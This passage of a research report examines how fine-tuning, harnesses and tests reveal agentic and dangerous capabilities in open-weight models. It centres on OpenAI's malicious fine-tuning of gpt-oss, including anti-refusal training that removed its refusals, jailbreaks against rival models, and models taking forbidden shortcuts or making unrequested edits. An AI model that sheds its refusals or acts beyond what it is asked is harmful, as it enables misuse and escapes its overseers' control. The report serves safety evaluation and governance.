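| 10,000 | 35.0% | 16.9% |
| 100,000 | 55.7% | 26.2% |

Training on 316 examples made the model better at command-line tasks but worse at repairing software. Training on 100,000 examples roughly doubled its score on the command-line test and more than tripled its score on the software repair test.

### Selecting the useful parts of a run

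*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), from the CodeArts Model Team, builds on the idea of training on fewer, better examples. Its method, STITCH, first predicts whether each run is good from simple features, such as the number of tool calls and the share that succeed. A language model then divides the promising runs into segments and scores each from 1 to 10. The training uses only the valuable segments, which can include good work from a run that was poor overall.

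The team trained models on 752 Python examples and tested them in mini-SWE-agent, averaging three runs. On SWE-bench Verified, STITCH raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 26.6% to 43.4%, while ordinary filtering raised it to 34.4%. After STITCH, the model was more likely to write commands that ran and to finish and submit its work.

Much of that improvement may have come from adapting the model to the harness. Song and colleagues list the released Qwen3-Coder-30B at 51.6% in OpenHands, higher than its score in mini-SWE-agent even after the STITCH training. The model's poor default score in mini-SWE-agent therefore greatly understated its skill, and training on the 752 examples did not raise the model above what its original weights could already do in OpenHands.

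Larger models gained less. GLM-4.5-Air rose from 42.2% to 48.4%, GLM-4.7 from 66.8% to 68.4% and MiniMax-M2.5 from 73.8% to 75.8%. Ordinary filtering lowered the scores of GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5 by one to two points. The released MiniMax-M2.5 also scored 75.8% on the official leaderboard with high reasoning effort, so changing a setting may have raised its score as much as the training did. The CodeArts team suggests that the strongest models were near this benchmark's limit. Another likely reason is that their developers had already trained them heavily as agents, which may also help explain why OpenAI made only small gains when it fine-tuned gpt-oss.

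The same team found a much larger gain where GLM-4.7 probably lacked knowledge. ArkTS is a programming language for Huawei's HarmonyOS, and little public code is written in it. On 168 requests to build an app, 42.8% of GLM-4.7's projects compiled before training on 924 examples, and 61.3% compiled after. Most of the original errors broke rules specific to ArkTS, such as its ban on a kind of loosely typed variable allowed in TypeScript, a related language. The examples seem to have taught the model facts about the language rather than a habit of persisting.

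A training recipe that works well on one model can fail badly on a close relative. *Klear-AgentForge* applied its supervised training to another 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek's outputs, and the model's scores on almost every test fell to about 0. The paper's review of the runs found that the model wrote such long reasoning before each tool call that it used up its 64,000-token limit before finishing. This failure is little evidence about the model's underlying skill, because a shorter reasoning budget or a different mix of training examples might have avoided it.

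### What the training costs

Raoof and colleagues report that one supervised training run on 10,000 examples took 160 hours of GPU time. Their main reinforcement learning run used 24 GPUs for about 46 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU per hour, the first run would cost about $480 and the second about $3,300. OpenThoughts trained *OpenThinkerAgent-8B-RL* on 9,437 teacher runs and 5,000 reinforcement learning tasks, according to its model card.

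Finding a good training recipe cost far more than following one. At 160 GPU-hours each, the 95 experiments on task sources took 15,200 GPU-hours, or about $46,000. That excludes the cost of generating the teachers' runs, testing the trained models and paying the researchers. But the team published its data, models and code, so later users can skip the search. Each such release lowers the cost of reaching a given score, even if computing prices stay the same.

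The other resources needed depend on the method and the size of the model. Xiao and colleagues needed very few examples, but four doctoral students worked with GPT-5 to produce them. The CodeArts team used between 64 and 256 specialised processors to train models with 30 billion to 355 billion parameters. Song and colleagues had to run about 13,000 separate software environments across several machines. An individual could plausibly afford to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with published data, but training the largest open-weight models still requires an organisation.

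### Contaminated and faulty tests

A trained model could also score well because it has seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues from 12 public Python projects, whose developers have since published the fixes. An agent can find a fix during the test by searching the web or reading the project's later history. Song and colleagues blocked the commands that display this history. The CodeArts team blocked web access as well, and counted a run as a failure if it used a forbidden history command.

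Training data can also overlap with the test. *Klear-AgentForge* removed any training repository that appeared in the test set, and the CodeArts team removed related issues. These measures cannot remove fixes that were in a model's pre-training data.

Memorised fixes could distort a comparison of a model before and after training. A model that remembers a fix but seldom edits files would fail the test before training. Once it learned to use the tools, it could apply the fix from memory, and its score would overstate its skill at repairing unfamiliar software.

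Tests of other kinds of work can show whether the training had a wider effect. Raoof and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on data drawn from software issues and from questions about Linux and cryptocurrency. Its score then rose from 6.8% to 47.8% on MedAgentBench, which uses simulated medical records, and from 9.3% to 44.0% on a test of financial research. Memorised software fixes cannot explain those gains, which suggest that much of what the model learned was a general way of working with tools. However, the researchers counted each model's best result from the harnesses they tried.

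The tests can reject correct repairs or accept wrong ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, checked SWE-Gym's hidden tests by writing alternative repairs and running them. They first had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejected correct repairs, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. One test, for example, required a private function not mentioned in the issue.

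When the researchers added the missing requirement to the descriptions of faulty tasks, the untrained model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight attempts. On one task they rose from none to seven. The model could already do the work, but the tests had checked for a requirement that the descriptions left out. Training on 512 audited tasks instead of 512 original ones improved the final model by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set.

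Other tests accept repairs that do not work. Zhang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the repairs that passed in SWE-Gym were wrong, and they cite research in which stricter tests rejected a fifth of the repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified. If a fifth of each model's passing repairs were rejected, SWE-Master's score would fall from 61.4% to about 49% and the released Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's from 6.2% to about 5%, so most of the gain from training would remain.

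## What did OpenAI learn by fine-tuning gpt-oss before releasing it?

The models that gained most from agentic training had started with low scores. gpt-oss-120b started high, at 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI had already trained it to browse the web, run Python code and call functions that developers define. Before its release, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it further to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. They called this method malicious fine-tuning and used it to estimate F(B) in biology and cybersecurity. The training greatly changed one of the biology scores but had little effect on the cybersecurity scores.

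### The assumed attacker

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in one of these if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, for example, it would have to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could make gpt-oss reach High capability after its release.

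Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect data on dangerous subjects, and a computing budget of around seven figures in US dollars. They assumed the attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

That budget is large even compared with the cost of training the original model. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 GPUs, which would cost about $6.3 million at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. But the seven-figure budget is the attacker's, and OpenAI left estimates of what malicious fine-tuning costs for later work, so readers can't tell how much of that budget its researchers used.

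The researchers continued reinforcement learning on a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b, using the same software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. One stage, anti-refusal training, rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought its refusal rate on such requests close to 0%, and with some tuning the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Further training aimed to improve the model's skill in biology or cybersecurity.

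An attacker can remove a model's refusals for far less than a million dollars. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that when other researchers attacked the best defences against such tampering, the defences held for only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. It adds that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The expensive part of OpenAI's experiment was training the model for skill, which needed specialist data.

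### Biology: a zero that measured refusal

One of the four biology tests required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score roughly 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused every question, and the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts.

The model attempted none of the questions (t = 0), so the test didn't measure how often it would succeed when it tried. Treating the 0% as a measure of biological knowledge would have been badly wrong, as anyone who removed the refusals would have quickly found.

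The comparison with other open-weight models is misleading in the same way. DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking also refused many of these questions, but the researchers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) on them and sampled repeatedly until they got an answer. The 0% for gpt-oss is therefore a default score (D), while the figures for the other three are closer to best scores (E). This makes gpt-oss look much the safest of the four, although after fine-tuning its score was within the noise of the other three.

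The model seldom refused questions in the other three biology tests, so those scores mostly reflected skill, and training changed them less. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built a training set for that weakness. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on the other three tests. Taking the most common answer from many copies of the model did not help on the one test where the researchers tried it.

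Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the web browser. If they had trained only for biological skill and left the refusals in place, they might have concluded that fine-tuning did very little.

The researchers also checked whether leaving out pre-training material had limited the model's knowledge. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but not o4-mini. The two models still did about equally well in biology once the researchers had removed refusals from both. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore not gain much quickly by training the model on more biology text. The inference is weak because halving some datasets is a small change, and an attacker might add material that neither model saw. Wallace and colleagues list among the paper's limitations that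 further pre-training could produce additional gains.

### Cybersecurity: no refusals to remove

gpt-oss had never refused a request in the cybersecurity tests, so any improvement had to come from somewhere else. The main test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers trained the model on 264 challenges, including all those they had classed as high-school or university level, and gave it a command line, security tools and a browser. They blocked websites that published solutions.

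OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. Training raised the score slightly, but the increase was within the original score's error bars. According to the model card, the fine-tuned version scored 3 percentage points below o3.

Other ways of getting more out of the model did little better. The researchers trained it on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model, and separately had it propose several next steps and pick the best. No method added more than four percentage points. They also estimated what an attacker could achieve by trying again and again, using the formula

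pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α allows for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and this is the earlier formula for repeated attempts. If α is 0.5, then 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, and a model with a 10% success rate has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once instead of a nearly 100% chance.

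From the scores they had, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They noted that an attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not. How useful the model's skill is therefore depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for its user.

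The hardest tests were five emulated computer networks, in which a model had to find several weaknesses and exploit them in sequence. Every model, including o3, scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's model card, which covers tests of the release version instead of the near-final copy, reports that no model solved any network even with hints.

A model can improve and still score 0%. OpenAI ran 30 trials per test, and a model with a 1% chance of success on each would fail all 30 about 74% of the time. A model could also have become better at individual steps without ever completing the whole sequence. The results on the networks show that gpt-oss was far from a competent autonomous attacker, but the networks were too hard to show whether training had helped.

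### Skill or habit?

Wallace and colleagues concluded that most of the failures had little to do with knowledge of hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misunderstood how long its tools would run and made errors calling them. It also neglected hints, dropped promising approaches and sometimes gave up and guessed. Even after training, it did not try the browser in 74% of runs, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. The researchers called these failures of general agentic capability. They were not surprised that hacking practice did little to fix them, since OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which started at 6.2% on SWE-bench Verified, had far more room to improve.

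The explanation is plausible, but the list of failures mixes missing skills with possible tendencies. Misunderstanding a time limit is a lack of skill, but giving up early may be a tendency, as it partly was for o1 in *PaperBench*. The alternatives Wallace and colleagues describe don't include a prompt telling the model to persist, a harness that prevents it from stopping, or the reminders of remaining rounds that Song and colleagues used. So although the study separates refusal from inability, it doesn't show which failures happened because the model quit rather than because it was unable to do the task.

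OpenAI's cybersecurity training set was also small. Together AI reports training a coding agent from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on more than 4,500 software tasks in six days on 64 H100 GPUs. That is about 9,200 GPU-hours, or $28,000 at $3 an hour, and $1 million would buy about 36 times as much computing. A shortage of suitable challenges may therefore have limited OpenAI's cybersecurity training more than money did, and a determined attacker could write more challenges.

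### The experiment that OpenAI left out

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for two of its three risk categories. The third, AI self-improvement, is the most relevant to whether a model is an agent. To reach "High" in that category, a model must be as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Wallace and colleagues set the category aside, saying that gpt-oss was not close to this level and that it was "unlikely that incremental fine-tuning would substantially increase these agentic capabilities".

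Distance from the threshold can't be the whole reason, because the same paper also describes existing frontier models as "solidly below" the High level in cybersecurity, and OpenAI did fine-tune for cybersecurity. OpenAI must have based its decision largely on the prediction that training would not help much.

OpenAI tested self-improvement without training for it, by running the released model and the anti-refusal version on software and research tasks. gpt-oss scored two percentage points below o4-mini at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI staff, and all the models did about equally well on the 477 SWE-bench Verified issues OpenAI used. These results estimate what users could get from the weights with OpenAI's harness, but they don't measure F(B).

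Three facts support the prediction. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss on many software and research tasks, so a small amount of extra training has less to add. In cybersecurity, agentic failures persisted despite OpenAI's best methods. The CodeArts team made small gains with GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.5, which were already strong agents.

The cybersecurity experiment was a poor substitute for training gpt-oss on software or research tasks. OpenAI trained the model on hacking challenges, and the paper attributed the small gain to the model's earlier agentic training. The same explanation was the reason for not training it on software or research tasks. OpenAI did not report testing this explanation by training gpt-oss on a few thousand new software tasks and measuring the change, although it had the training software, harness and tests to do so.

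The gpt-oss score was also not near the top of the scale. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, lists scores that developers have reported for their own models, including 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had released by the end of 2025. Because that is a different model, its score shows only that a model could score above 62.4% on the test.

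The most direct evidence against the prediction that fine-tuning would not "substantially" help comes from Cosine, which sells coding agents and so has a commercial interest in the result. Cosine trained gpt-oss-120b on synthetic software tasks, and its *First look* reports that the first round improved the model's score on SWE-bench Pro by 20% over the baseline. The announcement does not make clear whether that means 20 percentage points or a rise of one fifth. If the baseline were 20%, the first would double the score and the second would add only 4 points. Only the larger gain would be strong evidence against the prediction.

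Large gains by other models are weaker evidence, because those models started with much lower scores. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes a 72-billion-parameter open-weight model whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 11% to 39.0%.

OpenAI's two reasons also differ in strength. gpt-oss was probably far from matching a mid-career research engineer, and it could have gained ten points on a coding test without coming close. That is enough for the decision about severe risk, but it doesn't show that the released weights were near their limit as an agent, which matters to someone deciding how to describe gpt-oss.

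### How far the results can be trusted

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated what an attacker could do. Their training dataset was small and uneven, with many cryptography challenges and none based on previously unknown flaws in real software. Their harnesses were basic, while other researchers had improved hacking results with harnesses that track progress and delegate work to sub-agents. These limitations make the measured F(B) too low.

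Another limitation has the opposite effect, making the extra danger from gpt-oss look larger than it was. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, so they underestimated the worst that an attacker could do with those models. In the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, Wallace and colleagues concluded that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". They also warned against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

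OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11. It declined, for example, to pick the best of several attempts throughout the tests, because it expected little further gain. METR (2025) counted 17 recommendations of its own and judged that OpenAI had implemented eight and partly addressed one. One of the eight was to report refusal rates before and after training and to distinguish failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of capability.

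METR's main remaining complaint was about the threshold. OpenAI says it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry, but it has published neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them, so outsiders can't check its conclusion that fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High. OpenAI's published argument instead relies on a comparison with o3, which it had judged to be below High and which was generally stronger than fine-tuned gpt-oss. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold in biology, where it had beaten expert baselines on three of four tests. A modest improvement in elicitation could therefore change the conclusion.

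METR's review was also limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval, though it reports that this did not change its conclusions. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether releasing the weights was wise, or to consider better-funded actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights, which others could train further.

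### Whether other developers have repeated it

As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning before release. Most developers' technical reports on such models described no tampering tests. They add that researchers still poorly understand "capability overhangs", cases where a small modification makes an open-weight model much more capable than its advertised scores suggest. Their survey does not cover later models.

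Other groups cannot copy OpenAI's experiment exactly, because Wallace and colleagues published only its outline and kept the fine-tuned weights private to avoid helping attackers. But removing a model's safeguards, the least expensive part, is easy to reproduce, and outside researchers have done something similar with models already in circulation. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. Removing the safeguards substantially increased the models' dangerous capabilities in biochemistry and cybersecurity, and did so more in larger models. Reporting only how often a model refuses may therefore leave out more about its dangerous capabilities when the model is large.

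*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a standard safety card with a box for whether testing has confirmed that users can fine-tune a model past its safeguards. A developer could tick that box after running only the anti-refusal half of OpenAI's experiment. That half would have exposed the misleading zero in biology, but it would not show how much better a model could become at hacking or working as an agent with further training.

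## Which claims does each kind of test support?

Someone who calls a model "not an agent" may mean that it does not act unasked (Claim 1), that it declines to act when asked (Claim 2), that no prompt or harness makes it a competent agent (Claim 3), or that no training within a budget B would make it one (Claim 4). Each kind of agency test is relevant to only some of these claims.

The table matches these claims with four kinds of test. A result is positive if the model does what the claim denies. "Supports" means that a negative result is evidence for the claim, and stronger evidence the harder the tester tried to get a positive one. "Refutes if positive" means that a positive result is evidence against the claim, but a negative one is only weak evidence for it. "Says nothing" means that neither result is evidence for or against the claim. The entries assume that the tester reports only a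 score or, for propensity tests, a rate of action.

| Test | Claim 1: does not act unasked | Claim 2: declines when asked | Claim 3: cannot, with any prompt or harness | Claim 4: cannot, with training up to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompting | Says nothing | Refutes if positive | Refutes if positive | Refutes if positive |
| Best prompt and harness | Says nothing | Refutes if positive | Supports | Refutes if positive |
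| Propensity tests under varied conditions | Supports | Supports | Says nothing | Says nothing |
| Fine-tuning up to budget B | Says nothing | Says nothing | Supports | Supports |

A low default score supports none of the four claims. It is also the easiest evidence to collect, since anyone can ask a new model to fix a few bugs and see that it stops early.

### The hard cells

A low default score is not enough to support Claim 2, because the model may have tried and failed. The tester also has to count the tasks on which the model did nothing, as Singh and colleagues did in *EmailBench*.

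A high score with the best prompt and harness is evidence against Claim 2, since a model can't repair hundreds of bugs while declining to act. But the score is evidence against it only for requests worded like that prompt, because a model such as GPT-4.1 may still hand back control early without reminders to persist.

Propensity tests record whether a model acts, not how well it acts, so a rate alone is not evidence for or against Claims 3 and 4. The transcripts can show more, because a model that sets itself a long task and completes it is able to do that task.

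Asking a model how it would behave is not a propensity test. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) examines questionnaires that describe a scenario to a model and rate the safety of its answer, and argues against treating those ratings as measures of how the model will behave across real deployments. If a model writes "I would ask before changing the file," the tester still has to give it a file and see whether it asks.

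Fine-tuning can support Claim 3 but cannot refute it. If a model stays a poor agent after serious training, it was probably a poor agent before, because its best score without training (E) cannot exceed its best score with training (F(B)). If it becomes a good agent, Claim 3 may still be true of the released model, because training changed the weights. The less training it took, the more likely it is that the released model already had the skill.

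### What successes and failures prove about capability

A single combination of prompt, harness and affordable training that works refutes Claim 4. If it works without training, it also refutes Claim 3. Failed combinations can't prove either claim, however many are tested, because the next one might work.

The success must not come from luck or a copied fix, so when the tester reruns the winning combination on new tasks, the score must still be high enough to count as agency.

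A failed attempt to bring out a capability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the attempt was more thorough. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that some affordable training run would turn a model into an agent, and that their search would find such a run 80% of the time if one exists. If the search fails, the chance that one exists falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. For a second tester, whose search would find such a run only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%. Both testers can report that they "found no way to make the model an agent", but the first has much stronger evidence that no such run exists.

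Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous, but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang adds that in the same month Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive tests. Krueger is right that no test can prove that a model lacks a skill. But a failed search by a capable tester can still make it much less likely that the model has the skill, provided that the tester reports what the search involved.

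Tests that alter the weights leave less room for doubt than tests that only prompt the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary tests of inputs and outputs as giving only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, and simulated tampering, such as hostile fine-tuning, as giving "tighter upper bounds". Strictly, a tampering test also gives a lower bound, and its result is an upper bound only for users who would not get worse behaviour from the model than the tester did.

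### What none in 300 runs proves about propensity

If a model even once changes a file that nobody asked it to change, its rate of doing so under those conditions is above zero, but one instance shows little else. If it happened once in 300 runs, the true rate could be as low as about 0.02% or as high as about 1.6% (each limit at 95% confidence).

If it never happened, the tester can still calculate how high the rate might be. Let p be the chance of the act in one run. The chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

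n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is a 95% upper bound on the true rate, because at any higher rate the tester would have seen at least one act more than 95% of the time.

If a model never acts unasked in 300 runs, the upper bound on its rate of doing so is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be zero, but the test cannot rule out 1%. At that rate, the model would act unasked about 10,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs with no such acts. A user who wants the behaviour can also keep asking, and at a rate of 1% has an even chance of seeing it within 69 attempts.

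The 3/n formula gives too low a bound if the runs are not independent. In *Instrumental Choices*, GPT-5.5 never took the forbidden shortcut in 168 runs, which gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate at which it does so. Those runs covered seven tasks in eight versions, with three repeats of each version. If the repeats of a version always came out alike, the 168 runs would count as only 56 independent runs, and the bound would be 5.2%. If all versions of a task also came out alike, they would count as seven, and the bound would be 35%. (The last two figures use the exact formula, because 3/n is too rough for small n.) The correct bound depends on how much outcomes vary within a task, which a tester can't measure when every outcome is the same.

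The bound also applies only to the test conditions, and changing the harness alone can greatly alter the rate, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The bound no longer applies once the weights change, because the tester has never run the fine-tuned copy. The old result may still be a reasonable guess about a lightly altered copy, but not a guarantee. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, warn that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can cause undesired behaviour that standard evaluations often miss.

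### A trainable model is not thereby inclined to act

Capability also does not imply propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone to develop a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. Similarly, a model that becomes a competent agent after training on a few thousand examples is not necessarily autonomous as released, and it may not start work by itself.

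Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's high score after training shows how well the trained version finished work the harness assigned, not whether either version starts work unasked. To test that, a tester would have to ask both versions plain questions about code and count the unrequested edits. A model with a high F(B) and no such edits would be a skilled agent that waits for instructions. Both versions need testing because their rates of unrequested edits may differ. Training on long tasks may make a model more inclined to act, as may have happened with Kimi K3.

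Capability matters most when the danger is that people will misuse a model, because the person supplies the intention. Propensity matters as well when the danger is that the model will do things nobody wants. Tse and colleagues cover misuse and accidents but leave out loss of control because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. That is a fair account of the evidence, but the absence of evidence is not very reassuring, since developers lose sight of how people use a model after publishing its weights, as Tse and colleagues also note.

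### When evidence about propensity is enough

Suppose a company runs a model only inside its own product. It writes the system prompt, supplies the harness, controls all training and keeps the logs, while users control only their requests. Propensity tests can then support a claim such as "this product does not edit files unless you ask it to", because the company can test the model under the conditions in which people use it. The company can also measure how often the product makes unrequested edits in real use, test again after each update and withdraw the product if the rate rises.

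*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the arguments that developers use to show that a system is safe. Its example of one such argument assumes that the system is capable of serious harm, but that controls restrict it, nobody will modify it to get round the controls, and nobody will steal the weights.

The argument weakens as the company gives up control. If it lets customers connect the model to their own software, they can write their own system prompts and harnesses, so the company needs to know E. If it offers fine-tuning as a service, it needs to know F(B), even though it keeps the weights. Qi and colleagues undid a model's refusals using only such a service. A company can screen the training data, limit the amount of training and test the result, so B is smaller than it would be for open weights. But Casper and colleagues list reliable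 detection of disguised harmful training data as an open problem.

A company that publishes the weights gives up all of this control, because anyone can then modify the model without having to steal it. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the key flaw of existing evaluations is that they study only the released version. Once the weights are public, a claim that the model is safe because it is incapable must hold "regardless of how it is modified or used", in the words of an example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The paper also gives safety training that enforces refusals as an example of this type of argument, but the two examples do not belong together, because refusal training creates a tendency that a downloader can remove.

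Tse and colleagues make the same distinction between hosted and open models. They would judge a hosted model as its provider deploys it, and an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning. The same weights can therefore be acceptable to host but too risky to publish.

### "Few users will pay for the training"

A developer might reply that this standard is unrealistic because most people who download a model never train it, and fewer still would spend thousands of dollars turning it into an agent. On this view, the released model's usual behavior is representative of nearly all its use.

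This is a good reply to someone who wants to know what the model will do straight after download. It also has some force for the largest models, since Tse and colleagues accept that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

However, only one group has to do the work of modifying the model. Tse and colleagues divide potential users into ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with the resources of an AI developer. They argue that the interaction between these tiers matters most, because a professional team can publish a modified model that ordinary users then download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that gpt-oss-120b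 is downloaded over three million times a month. If one in 100,000 of those downloads led to a published agentic version, about 30 new versions would appear every month.

Rarely used versions of a model can account for most of its unrequested acts. Suppose the released model acts unasked in 0.1% of sessions, a version that someone has trained further does so in 20%, and that version has 2% of all use. The overall rate is then 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 0.5%, five times the rate that the developer measured. The figures are invented, but they show that the overall rate can be well above the developer's even if few people train the model.

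The reply also depends on costs that are falling as researchers publish training data and recipes. Even where it is correct, it is a forecast of what users will do and doesn't show a limit on the model. A developer who accepts the reply should write "we expect few people to train this model into an agent" and give reasons, instead of writing that the model is not an agent.

### How the EU's Code separates the terms

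The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes many of these points as commitments. Companies may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

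The Code lists capabilities, propensities and affordances separately, and describes propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". It defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects, so that a tester can measure the full range likely to be attainable. By this definition, a tester should look for the conditions in which a model is most inclined to act, as well as those in which it acts most skilfully.

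Capability comes first when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The European Commission's text requires companies to define risk tiers by capability and lets them add propensities. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached, and a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation and improvements after the test. Before release, they must send the EU's AI Office a report that compares the risk from the safeguarded model with the risk from the fully elicited model. They must also give testers enough engineering support to find refusals that artificially lower a capability score, as happened when gpt-oss scored zero in biology.

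The Code's standards for good evidence match the asymmetries above. They include adequate sample sizes and repeated tests under different conditions, such as prompts of different strength. A company must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and update its report if capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing during use. A claim that a model is not an agent needs similar expiry conditions. These are easy to apply to a hosted model, because the developer knows when it has changed the model or its tools, but harder to apply after an open release, when other people make the changes and the developer may never hear of them.

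The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers report about elicitation with the Code's requirements. Among other details, it records whether a company varied the amount of computing allowed in a test.

### What the 2026 proposals for open weights ask

Proposals published in 2026 concentrate on what other people could make of a model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that assessing the worst case requires tests under malicious fine-tuning. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, gives the most detailed procedure. Under this framework, developers should consider a range of possible downstream versions instead of a single model, simulate fine-tuning, weight editing,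 merging and other alterations, and give auditors full access to the weights. They should also test again after any material change in training, tools, agent capabilities or form of release.

The result places a model in one of three zones. Full open release is appropriate only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model and for modified versions that others might make. In the middle zone, the developer releases the model in stages or only to approved users. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3. It gave the model to vetted security partners first, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the weights last. In the highest zone, the developer suspends the release.

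The framework does not put a figure on the budget. Its strongest actor has expertise, data, money and computing "comparable to a developer team", which might mean $100,000 or $100 million. Casper and colleagues also note that researchers measure tampering in tokens, training steps, computing or effort, which makes their results hard to compare.

Zhang proposes that a developer specify B before testing by describing the assumed attacker's technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers fix before a trial. Writing the profile in advance stops a developer from looking at the results and then choosing an attacker too weak to be a problem. Zhang designed the scheme for weapons and cyberattacks, but a profile such as "two engineers with $20,000 and six weeks" would work equally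 well for Claim 4.

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only after demonstrating that it is safe. If Krueger is right that tests cannot prove safety, no developer could literally meet that condition. Developers could meet it if "demonstrated" meant that a tester with a stated profile had tried to elicit the danger and failed.

Practice lags behind these proposals. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation approaches they propose, and most met none.

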